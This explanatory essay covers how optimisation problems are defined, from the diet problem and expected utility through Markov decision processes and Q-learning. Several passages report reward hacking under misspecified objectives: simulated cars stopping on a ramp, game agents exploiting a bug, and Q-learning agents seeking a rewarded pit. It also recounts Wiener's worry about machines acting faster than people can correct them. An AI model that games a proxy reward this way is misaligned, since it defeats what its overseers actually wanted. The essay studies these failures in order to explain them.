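# How AI systems define an optimal outcome and choose the variables it depends on

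## The parts of an optimisation problem

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the available option that scores best under a stated rule. Much of artificial intelligence depends on it. A route planner compares routes by predicted travel time and returns the quickest. Training a language model adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that its output scores better on some measure. In both cases, "best" means only the best score among the options compared. Before the search begins, someone therefore has to choose which variables describe an option and which rule turns those variables into a score.

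The quantities that a system is free to set are its decision variables. They form a list, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and each way of filling in the list is one option. The objective function f gives every option a single number. Constraints are conditions that an option must meet, and the options that meet all of them make up the feasible set X. The whole problem then fits on one line:

**maximise f(x) over all x in X**

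An optimum is an option x\* in X for which f(x\*) ≥ f(x) for every x in X. Minimising a quantity, such as a cost or an error, fits the same definition because it is equivalent to maximising the negative of that quantity. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe write the constraints as functions of x, some of which must not exceed zero and others of which must equal zero. X is the set of every x that satisfies these constraints.

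Even the list of variables, x, involves a decision. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022), by Martins and Ning, gives the example of a rectangular aircraft wing. A designer can describe it by its span b and its chord c (the distance from front edge to back edge), or by its area S = bc and its aspect ratio b²/S. Any two of the four determine the others. If all four were free variables, the search could return a wing measuring 10 metres by 2 metres with an area of 50 square metres, which is impossible. The search cannot change a quantity missing from the list, such as the wing's material.

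### A diet from three foods

The NEOS Guide, a reference site on optimisation, has an example small enough to check by hand. It is a miniature of the diet problem, one of the oldest in the field, which the mathematician George Dantzig later tried on his own meals. A buyer wants the cheapest daily diet from three foods:

| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A (units) | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 |
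| Milk | $0.23 | 500 | 121 |
| Bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 |

The diet must supply between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A, with at most 10 servings of any food. Writing c, m and b for the servings of corn, milk and bread gives the full problem:

```
minimise     0.18c + 0.23m + 0.05b
subject to   5,000 ≤ 107c + 500m ≤ 50,000
             2,000 ≤ 72c + 121m + 65b ≤ 2,250
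             0 ≤ c, m, b ≤ 10
```

The cheapest diet is about 1.94 servings of corn, 10 of milk and 10 of bread, for $3.15. The corn costs $0.35 and supplies 140 calories, the milk costs $2.30 and supplies 1,210, and the bread costs $0.50 and supplies 650, for a total of 2,000 calories. Bread supplies calories at about 0.08 cents each, milk at 0.19 and corn at 0.25, so the cheapest way to reach 2,000 is to use all the bread allowed, then all the milk, and get the last 140 calories from corn. That diet already contains 5,208 units of vitamin A, so the vitamin requirement does not raise the cost.

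Without the cap of 10 servings, and with everything else unchanged, the cheapest diet contains no corn. It consists of 10 servings of milk and about 12.15 of bread, and costs $2.30 + $0.61 = $2.91. The milk provides exactly 5,000 units of vitamin A and 1,210 calories, and the bread provides the other 790 calories.

No diet that meets the requirements can cost less than this one. If each calorie is priced at 0.0769 cents and each unit of vitamin A at 0.0274 cents, the nutrients in a serving of bread are worth 5 cents and those in a serving of milk 23 cents, which is exactly what the foods cost. The nutrients in a serving of corn are worth about 8.5 cents, but corn costs 18. So no food supplies nutrients for less than these prices. At these prices, the required 2,000 calories and 5,000 units of vitamin A come to $1.54 + $1.37 = $2.91, so any diet that supplies them must cost at least $2.91,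 which is what this one costs.

Removing a limit changed the optimum, although the foods, the prices and the objective stayed the same. Caps of 11 on milk and bread give a result in between, $2.99 with no corn. *Engineering Design Optimization* gives the general rule that removing a constraint either improves the best value or leaves it the same, because all the old options remain. Martins and Ning advise a designer whose optimum sits at a bound to ask why the bound is there. In the capped diet, milk and bread both sit at the limit of 10, and the cap costs the buyer 24 cents a day. That money is wasted if somebody typed 10 as a default, but not if somebody chose it to avoid twelve servings of bread.

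### The best value and the options that reach it

The maximum of a problem is a value, and the arg max is the option, or set of options, that reaches it. For minimisation, the terms are minimum and arg min. In the uncapped diet, the minimum is $2.91 and the arg min is the shopping list. A person drawing up a budget may need only the value, but a system that has to act needs the option.

Several options can tie for best. If corn cost about 8.47 cents a serving, its price would equal the value of its nutrients, and a range of diets containing some corn would cost the same $2.91. The objective scores these diets equally, so the result depends on details of the solver that nobody intended as a preference.

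A problem may also have no optimum. If the cap is lowered from 10 servings to 8, no diet qualifies, because eight servings of everything contain 2,064 calories but only 4,856 units of vitamin A. Such a problem is called infeasible. There is also no optimum when the score can improve without end. If the programmer removes the cap and forgets to add that servings cannot be negative, each serving of corn below zero takes 18 cents off the total, while the milk and bread that replace its nutrients add about 8.5 cents, so the total keeps falling. At minus 100 servings of corn, the diet costs minus $6.62. Martins and Ning describe the same mistake in structural design, where a program that minimises weight will arrive at negative thicknesses unless someone sets a lower bound. Boyd and Vandenberghe add a subtler case, in which the score approaches a limit that no option attains. For positive x, the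 function 1/x gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it.

A global optimum is a feasible option that no other feasible option beats, while a local optimum only has to beat or match its neighbours. The function x³ − 3x, another of Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples, has a local minimum at x = 1, where its value is −2. It has no global minimum, because its value is −18 at x = −3 and keeps falling as x decreases. A search that starts at x = 2 and takes only small downhill steps will stop at x = 1.

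The diet problem has no such traps because it is convex. Any blend of two feasible diets is also feasible, and it costs no more than the same blend of their two costs. Suppose a diet were the cheapest among its neighbours but a cheaper one existed far away. Mixing a little of the cheaper diet into the first would give a nearby feasible diet that costs less, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument shows that any local optimum of a convex problem is global.

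According to *Engineering Design Optimization*, one usually cannot prove that a complicated model has only one minimum. Reaching the same minimum from different starting points raises confidence that it is the only one, but does not prove it. The error of a neural network is an objective of this kind, so a trained network is usually the best that the search found, without proof that nothing better exists.

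### Four roles for a variable

The diet solver has all its data at the start. A system that acts in a changing world also takes readings as it runs, so it matters whether each quantity is one the system can change, one it can observe, one the objective scores, or one the designers left out.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies badly chosen objectives using a traffic simulation in which all four roles appear. A program controls a car that is about to join a highway. It sets the car's acceleration and observes the position and speed of its own car and of the cars immediately in front and behind. Its reward function, an objective for repeated decisions that gives a number at each step, scores the average speed of all the cars. The reward leaves out commute time, which the planners in the scenario wanted to keep short. Small neural networks trained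 on this reward learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp.

Keeping a car off the highway can raise the average speed, as in this made-up example. If ten cars slow to 25 metres per second to let an eleventh in, the average is 25. If the eleventh stays parked, its passenger never gets to work, but the other ten continue at 30 and the average across all eleven is 27.3.

The same division works for other systems, including two more of the simulations that Pan and colleagues ran:

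| Problem | May change | Observes | Objective scores | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-food diet | servings of each food | prices and nutrients, fixed in advance | cost | taste, variety |
| Highway merge | acceleration of one car | positions and speeds of nearby cars | average speed | commute time |
| Epidemic policy | strictness of distancing rules | test results | health and economic effects | political cost |
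| Insulin dosing | amount of insulin | last four hours of glucose readings and doses | health risk | cost of treatment |

A variable left out of the objective can still change. The stopped car's commute time rose enormously because nothing in the objective kept it low. The quantity a system observes may also differ from the one that matters. The epidemic program receives test results but not the true number of infections.

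Vitamin A enters the diet problem only through a minimum of 5,000 units, so a diet with 4,999 is ruled out and one with 9,000 gets no credit over one with 5,000. *Engineering Design Optimization* suggests that people often have difficulty deciding what belongs in the objective and what belongs in a constraint. For example, minimising the stress in a structure makes it needlessly heavy, so it usually makes more sense to minimise weight or cost and put a limit on stress.

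### More than one criterion

Suppose the buyer also dislikes monotony. A crude measure is the number of servings of whichever food appears most, and the buyer would like both this number and the cost to be small. These five diets all meet the calorie and vitamin limits (the figures are rounded):

| Diet | Corn | Milk | Bread | Cost | Servings of the most repeated food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 12.15 | $2.91 | 12.15 |
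| B | 0 | 10.62 | 11 | $2.99 | 11 |
| C | 1.94 | 10 | 10 | $3.15 | 10 |
| D | 4.67 | 9 | 8.84 | $3.35 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 7 | $3.55 | 10 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Diet C dominates diet E because it is equally monotonous and 40 cents cheaper. An option is Pareto optimal if no feasible option dominates it. Diets A to D are all Pareto optimal, since each is the cheapest diet possible at its level of monotony. If a single option were best on every criterion, it would be the clear choice, but Boyd and Vandenberghe observe that this doesn't happen very often.

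Mathematics alone can rule out only diet E. To choose among the other four, someone has to decide how much reducing monotony is worth. If the buyer would pay 10 cents to cut one serving of the most repeated food, diet B has the lowest total of the five, at $4.09. At 18 cents, diet C has the lowest, at $4.95.

### True and proxy objectives

The true objective is what the buyer actually wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The solver receives a function in its place, called a proxy objective. Misspecification is a difference between the two. Say that the buyer's true objective is cost plus those 18 cents a serving, but the programmer enters only cost and no cap. The solver returns diet A, which comes to $5.10 on the true objective, 15 cents worse than diet C. The solver worked correctly, because diet A is optimal for the problem that the programmer entered. Martins and Ning use the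 proverbial phrase "right answer to the wrong question". "Optimal" is always relative to a formulation, so a different option may be optimal under another objective, constraint or list of variables.

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds. A misweighted reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty on the hard acceleration that raises a car's emissions. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope misspecification measures over too narrow an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

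*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true objective as a function that assigns a number to each outcome. This function is too complex to codify exactly, so the system has to work from an approximation, or proxy. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the user's intent is the true objective and the prompt is the proxy, because a prompt omits the requirements the user took for granted and the alternatives the user had already rejected.

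The idea of a true objective is also problematic. A learning algorithm needs an explicit function, but according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), even a single person rarely has one coherent function in mind. The buyer above is idealised in having one. Few people could say whether they would pay 10 cents or 18 for less monotony, and the answer decides between diets B and C.

A proxy can follow the true objective closely in past data and still pick out the wrong option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains this in terms of the arg max: the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected proxy score need not be the one with the highest expected true score, even if the two scores correlate. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A car parked on the ramp is one of the few arrangements in which they don't, and optimising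 for speed produced it.

That paper also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and simulations by Pan and colleagues support this. They built nine misspecified rewards, and the true reward did not fall with four of them. One of the four was for a video game in which the agent flies a plane along a river. The misspecified reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game's own score. More capable agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and so scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane motionless at the start of the level, which also earned a high reward.

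## 1944 to 1960: a number for every outcome and a machine to maximise it

Every diet in the three-food problem has a known cost, so choosing between two diets only requires comparing their costs. Many decisions are harder because an option can lead to several outcomes and nobody knows in advance which will follow. Maximising a single number then requires a way to score a gamble. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions for such a score in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

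### Putting a number on a gamble

In one example, von Neumann and Morgenstern describe a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. This ranking doesn't show how strong each preference is. To find out, they would offer the person a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass with a 50–50 chance of being filled with tea or milk. Someone who takes the coffee must prefer coffee to milk more strongly than they prefer tea to coffee.

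Varying the odds turns this comparison into a measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. Economists call such a number a utility, u. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, each weighted by its probability p:

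**EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ**

The traveller is now offered two new lotteries. The cautious one gives an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. The bold one gives a 90% chance of Cardiff and a 10% chance of Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.9. By this measure the bold lottery is slightly better.

It isn't obvious that anyone should rank gambles by a weighted average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule from four axioms about preferences:

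- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which a lottery giving A with probability p, and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same third option is mixed into both. A lottery giving B with probability p, and C otherwise, is at least as good as one giving A with probability p, and C otherwise.

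The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u.

Continuity guarantees that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good as Bangkok, and for the traveller it is the one with a 0.75 chance of Cardiff. Independence allows that lottery to replace Bangkok inside the cautious lottery without making the cautious lottery better or worse. The cautious lottery then gives a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise. The bold lottery offers the same two prizes with a 0.9 chance of Cardiff, so the traveller should take it. A lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best prize in an equally good lottery between the best and worst prizes.

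The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Any other utility function for the same preferences has the form u′ = au + b, with a greater than zero, so it differs only in its zero point and unit, as Fahrenheit does from Celsius. With u′ = 4u + 1, the three cities score 1, 4 and 5, the cautious lottery scores 4.5 and the bold one 4.6, so the order is the same. Raising Bangkok alone from 0.75 to 0.9 also leaves the order of the cities unchanged, but the cautious lottery now scores 0.95 and beats the bold one. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore affect which lottery is preferred. The numbers do not allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who share all these utilities, although one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. Adding their utilities has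 no meaning without some further assumption.

### Doubts about the axioms

The usual defence of transitivity is that violating it can cost money. Someone who violates it might swap a ticket to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay to swap the Cardiff ticket for the original one. Each trade looks acceptable, but the person ends up with the same ticket and less money.

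Completeness is harder to defend. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that it might be more realistic to assume people sometimes can neither choose between two options nor call them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. If some options can't be compared, there is no single utility scale to maximise.

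Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough risk of death for $10. Many deny that they would, but crossing a street carries a small risk of death, and they would presumably do it to pick up a $10 bill.

In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known case against independence. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
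|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 guarantees $2,400, but prefer L3 to L4, because both are risky and L3 has the larger prize. Preferring L2 to L1 means 0.34u($2,400) is greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0). Preferring L3 to L4 means the first quantity is smaller than the second, so no utilities can fit both preferences.

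Researchers still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake. One way to defend the theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 may be worse than just winning nothing, and if so, the table leaves out a variable that matters.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where they are not. Under his longer list of axioms, a person's preferences determine both the utilities and the probabilities that represent the person's beliefs.

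All these axioms concern consistency, so someone who ranks Amsterdam above Cardiff can satisfy them as easily as someone who ranks it below. A designer can use the axioms to decide what form the objective should take, but has to get the numbers from another source.

### The cheapest diet of 1939

The numbers in the first large optimisation problem solved with the new methods came from tables of prices and nutrients. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had asked how cheaply a man could meet the official nutritional requirements, considering 77 foods and nine nutrients. Even naming the foods took judgement, because a model with one variable called "apple" treats all apples as the same. In *The Diet Problem* (1990), Dantzig recalls a passage in which Stigler wondered what counts as an apple. The vitamin C in 100 grams may range from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety, and it also matters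 whether the apple is fresh or has spent six months in a barrel.

Stigler knew of no technique for finding the exact minimum cost, so he used a shortcut to arrive at a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. He argued that the minimum could not be much lower.

Linear programming came out of Dantzig's work in 1946 and 1947 on mechanising the US Air Force's planning process. He began with a model of how the industries of an economy supply each other, then added alternative activities to choose from and an objective function to choose by. In a linear program, the objective is a sum of the variables, each multiplied by a constant, and every constraint limits a sum of the same kind. Dantzig also invented the simplex method, a procedure for solving such problems, and needed a problem to test it on.

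In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards ran the test on Stigler's data, a system of 9 equations in 77 unknowns. He divided the foods among nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators. They took about 120 man-days to find the optimum, $39.69, which was 24 cents less than the figure Stigler had reached with his shortcut.

### Why a linear optimum uses few foods

The optimal diet contained five of the 77 foods, a short list that follows from the mathematics. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists them as wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans.

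In a linear program, every pound of flour costs the same and adds the same nutrients. If a buyer starts with a diet inside the feasible set and changes it along a straight line, for instance by swapping beans for cabbage at a fixed rate, the cost either stays the same or falls steadily in one direction and rises steadily in the other. The buyer should therefore keep going in the cheaper direction until reaching a limit, such as a nutrient at its minimum or a food at zero. The buyer can then move along that limit in the same way, meeting further limits until reaching a corner, where so many limits hold exactly that they fix the diet completely. If every diet along an edge is optimal, so are the corners at its ends.

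With 77 quantities to determine, a corner needs at least 77 limits that hold exactly. At most nine of them can be nutrient minimums, so at least 68 foods must be at zero. At least one cheapest diet therefore uses no more than nine foods, however many are on sale. Similarly, the three-food diet without its cap had two minimums and ended up with two foods, milk and bread. The simplex method moves from one corner to a neighbouring one that improves the objective. It stops when no neighbour is better, because a local optimum of a linear program is also a global one. Checking every combination by hand would have been impractical, since there are nearly 20 million ways to choose just five foods from 77.

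A small change in prices usually leaves the best corner where it was, but a larger one can replace whole foods at once. *The Stigler diet* (Collins, 2012) lists the contents of Stigler's own version, which at 1939 prices included 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of navy beans and 57 cans of evaporated milk a year. At 1945 prices, pancake flour and pork liver replaced the beans and milk.

Few people would want to eat three quarters of a pound of dried beans every day. Dantzig says Stigler explained his model's weaknesses in detail. But Stigler also complained in a footnote that government experts recommended "low-cost" diets that cost twice as much as his, which infuriated a government home economist whom Dantzig asked for data. Some of the extra money may well have paid for things that Stigler's objective left out, such as taste and variety.

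### Dantzig goes on a diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation in California. His doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a linear program choose his meals. He expanded the list to over 500 foods and limited the intake to less than 1,500 calories a day. Cost no longer mattered to him, so he needed a new objective. The trouble with diets, he reasoned, is that one is always hungry, so the program should maximise the feeling of being full. No food table lists that. After much thought he settled on the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it:

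**maximise (w₁ − h₁)x₁ + (w₂ − h₂)x₂ + … + (wₙ − hₙ)xₙ**

Here xᵢ is the amount of food i, wᵢ its weight per unit and hᵢ the weight of water in that unit. His colleague Ray Fulkerson was sceptical and told him that they solved models "for others to follow, not for ourselves".

Dantzig asked his wife, Anne, to cook whatever RAND's IBM 701 computer came up with. The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it contained 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so the full weight of every gallon counted towards fullness. One false entry among more than 500 foods was enough to spoil the menu, because an error that makes a food look better than it is also makes the optimiser more likely to pick that food. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it as a variable, although correcting its water content would have fixed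 the actual mistake.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes, because salt has weight but no calories and the nutritional requirements didn't limit it. Dantzig mixed four cubes into a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why there was no maximum for salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The requirements were written for people who already knew to limit their salt. Dantzig added an upper bound of three cubes a day.

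The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered him no more than a couple of cupfuls of finely milled bran, so he put an upper bound on bran too. The following menu was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Dantzig attributed this to their quite similar nutritional contents. The new bound applied only to bran, so the menu could still include any amount of the next best source of whatever had made bran attractive.

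A limit on molasses would have led to the same problem with some other food. A more general fix would be to limit the property these foods share. If aᵢ is the amount of that property in a unit of food i, the single constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ K covers bran, molasses and every other food that contains it. But someone first has to identify the property, and Dantzig never did. Anne had tired of the game. She put him on her own diet, using the good ideas from the computed menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

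Dantzig published this account nearly forty years later, as an amusing story with remembered dialogue and no printouts. The exact amounts deserve some caution, and so does his claim that the bouillon cubes were the origin of upper bounds in linear programming. But the faults are what one would expect from the model he describes. Dry weight was a poor measure of a good dinner, yet he never changed the objective. Each repair removed or capped a single food, and the optimum moved to another corner of the feasible region with the same problem.

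### Stopping at good enough

Dantzig fixed the model but still searched for an optimum. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, questioned whether a decision-maker should look for an optimum at all. To maximise expected utility, a decision-maker must know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and must rank all the outcomes. Simon found no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations when they face complex choices.

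Simon's alternative begins with an aspiration level, a standard that an option must meet to be acceptable. The decision-maker examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In a linear program, satisficing replaces the objective "maximise f(x)" with the constraint f(x) ≥ k, where k is the aspiration level, and any plan that meets all the constraints is acceptable.

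One of Simon's reasons was the saving in computation. In chess, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of eight moves by each player. Simon tried two middle-game positions, looking only for a clearly good move, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. He called this a rough estimate, and two positions are a small sample.

Another reason was that people often have several goals with no common unit. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and pleasant work without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. A satisficer can set a separate minimum for each. The buyer in the three-food problem could likewise look for a diet that costs less than $3.20 and includes no more than ten servings of any food, without deciding how much extra to pay for variety.

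Simon had first met the problem in a 1930s study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which he describes in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Two city agencies agreed on the aims of the recreation programme but kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. Economics textbooks advised them to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but they had no way to measure that. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children play with adult guidance. Each judged spending by a goal he could connect to his own work. Simon found that wherever an organisation's real goal cannot be tied to particular actions, people substitute a more tangible one, and their choice depends on their experience and sometimes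 on their self-interest. Dantzig made the same kind of substitution when he used dry weight.

A natural objection to satisficing is that $25,000 for a house is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon answered that offers often arrive one by one, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Defenders of maximisation reply that the objective can include the costs of waiting and searching. Stigler, who had posed the diet problem, made this argument in 1961 about buying a used car, and Simon had already analysed the house sale in a similar way.

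A small example shows how the reply works. Suppose a house attracts one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on day three. If waiting is free, day three is worth $15,000 on average, so on day two the seller refuses only the lowest offer. That makes day two worth ($15,000 + $15,000 + $20,000) / 3, or about $16,667, so on day one the seller accepts only $20,000. Now suppose each day of waiting costs $2,000. On day two, waiting is worth $13,000, so day two is worth ($13,000 + $15,000 + $20,000) / 3 = $16,000. Subtracting the cost of the first wait leaves $14,000, so the seller should now accept $15,000 on day one as well as on day two, just as a satisficer with an aspiration level of $15,000 would.

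Simon accepted the mathematics. He even thought that, in the long run, an adjustable aspiration level might lead to the same choices as optimisation with search costs included. But he disputed that the seller could do the calculation, because it requires the probability of every offer on every future day, and few sellers know these. A real seller starts with a high price, watches what comes in and adjusts. The maximiser's reply therefore works best where the odds and costs are known.

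In the lecture, Simon said that a decision-maker can find the optimum for a simplified model of the world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. In their work on factory planning, he and his colleagues simplified by assuming that all costs were quadratic, which made the best production schedule easy to compute. The schedule was optimal under that assumption, but at best satisfactory in the actual factory.

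Satisficing would have only partly solved Dantzig's problem. If he had asked for a moderate amount of dry weight instead of as much as possible, an ordinary menu could have qualified, and the program would not have had to prescribe 500 gallons of anything. But a smaller quantity of vinegar would have qualified too. An aspiration level limits how far a system maximises a bad measure, but it does not correct the measure. AI researchers returned to the idea of limiting maximisation much later.

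### When nobody reads the menu

Every mistake in Dantzig's model was caught because a person looked at the result before acting on it or, at worst, tasted the food. He read the vinegar menu to Anne over the phone, they laughed, and he revised the model by the next day. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener considered what happens when nobody checks the result first. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines.

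Wiener thought humans could lose control of a machine because it acts faster than they do. He disagreed with the common assumption that a machine would always remain under control because humans had built it and could step in at any time. People may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. He compared this to driving, where the car may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

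An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Even a slow process can do this kind of damage if the owner learns about it too late.

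Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The article supports this with analogies, hypothetical cases and fables about magic that grants wishes too literally, rather than with events that had happened. Its argument depends on the machine's purpose differing from the user's and on the user being unable to correct the machine in time, and Dantzig's program met only the first of these conditions.

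Faster computers alone do not create the second condition. According to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), the diet problem took the clerks 120 days, an IBM 701 twelve minutes in 1953, and an ordinary PC less than a second by 2000. A person could still read the resulting menu before following it. That check disappears when the machine carries out its own answer or produces answers too quickly for anyone to read.

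Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even if the country did not survive.

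## From 1957: rewards for a sequence of decisions

Dantzig's program chose a whole day's food at once, and Monday's menu did not affect the foods available on Tuesday. A machine that steers a car or plays a war game has to make a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces in the next. In 1957 Richard Bellman, like Dantzig a mathematician at RAND, described a general form for such problems, the Markov decision process. Researchers still use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

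### States, actions and delayed rewards

A Markov decision process has five parts:

- A set of states. A state describes the situation the system is in, such as its position on a map.
- A set of actions that the system can take.
- Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- A reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each step.
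- A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

If the system receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its score for the whole run is the return:

**G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …**

With γ = 0.95, an immediate reward of 10 counts as 10, while the same reward ten steps later counts as about 6. A policy assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in each state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. Like the cheapest diet, it is an arg max, but the options are now complete policies. Averaging over uncertain outcomes is von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility rule. Adding up rewards over time is a further assumption that does not follow from their axioms.

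Bellman found that nobody has to compare whole policies with each other. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Whatever the system does first, it should then act optimally from the state where it ends up. This gives Bellman's optimality equation:

**V\*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)]**

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best available action. Anyone who knows V\* for every state can find the optimal policy by looking one step ahead.

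### A grid with two pits

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool built around a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent, meaning a system that acts, starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the opposite corner, eight steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Two other cells are pits, each four steps from the start, and falling into one gives a reward of −10 and ends the run. Two more cells are walls. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.95.

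The agent needs a move for each of 20 cells and has four moves to choose from, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, policies that assign one move to each cell. Bellman's equation avoids comparing them. From a cell next to the goal, the best move pays 10. From a cell two steps away, the best move costs 0.1 and leads to a cell worth 10, so the value is −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4. Repeating the calculation outwards from the goal gives these values:

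| Steps from the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 9.40 | 8.83 | 8.29 | 7.77 | 7.29 | 6.82 | 6.38 |

Students can edit the rewards, for example by adding a reward for stepping into a pit. After three moves, the agent may be standing next to a pit and five steps from the goal. It can step into the pit and collect that reward, or carry on towards the goal, which is worth 7.774 from there. The pit is therefore the better choice exactly when its reward is greater than 7.774. Jueng found the same threshold by numerical search.

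This threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ = 1, the pit's reward would have to be more than 9.6 for the pit to be the better choice. With γ = 0.5, anything above 0.44 would be enough, because the agent would give so little weight to a goal five steps away. Changing γ can therefore change which outcome is optimal, although people often treat it as a technical setting.

An agent that learns by trial and error does not start with the table of values. In Q-learning, the method that Jueng's tool teaches, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

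**Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]**

Here r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate, 0.3 by default. All estimates start at zero. The first time the agent reaches the goal, its estimate for the last move rises from 0 to 3, and the second time it rises to 5.1. Estimates for earlier moves can start to rise only after that first increase, so the increases spread backwards from the goal through the grid. The agent moves at random on 30% of steps, to explore, and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimate.

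Jueng set the pit reward to +20 and trained ten agents for 600 episodes each. All ten learned to go to the pit. The fault was in the reward, because the best policy under it ends in the nearest pit and has a value of 16.86 from the start.

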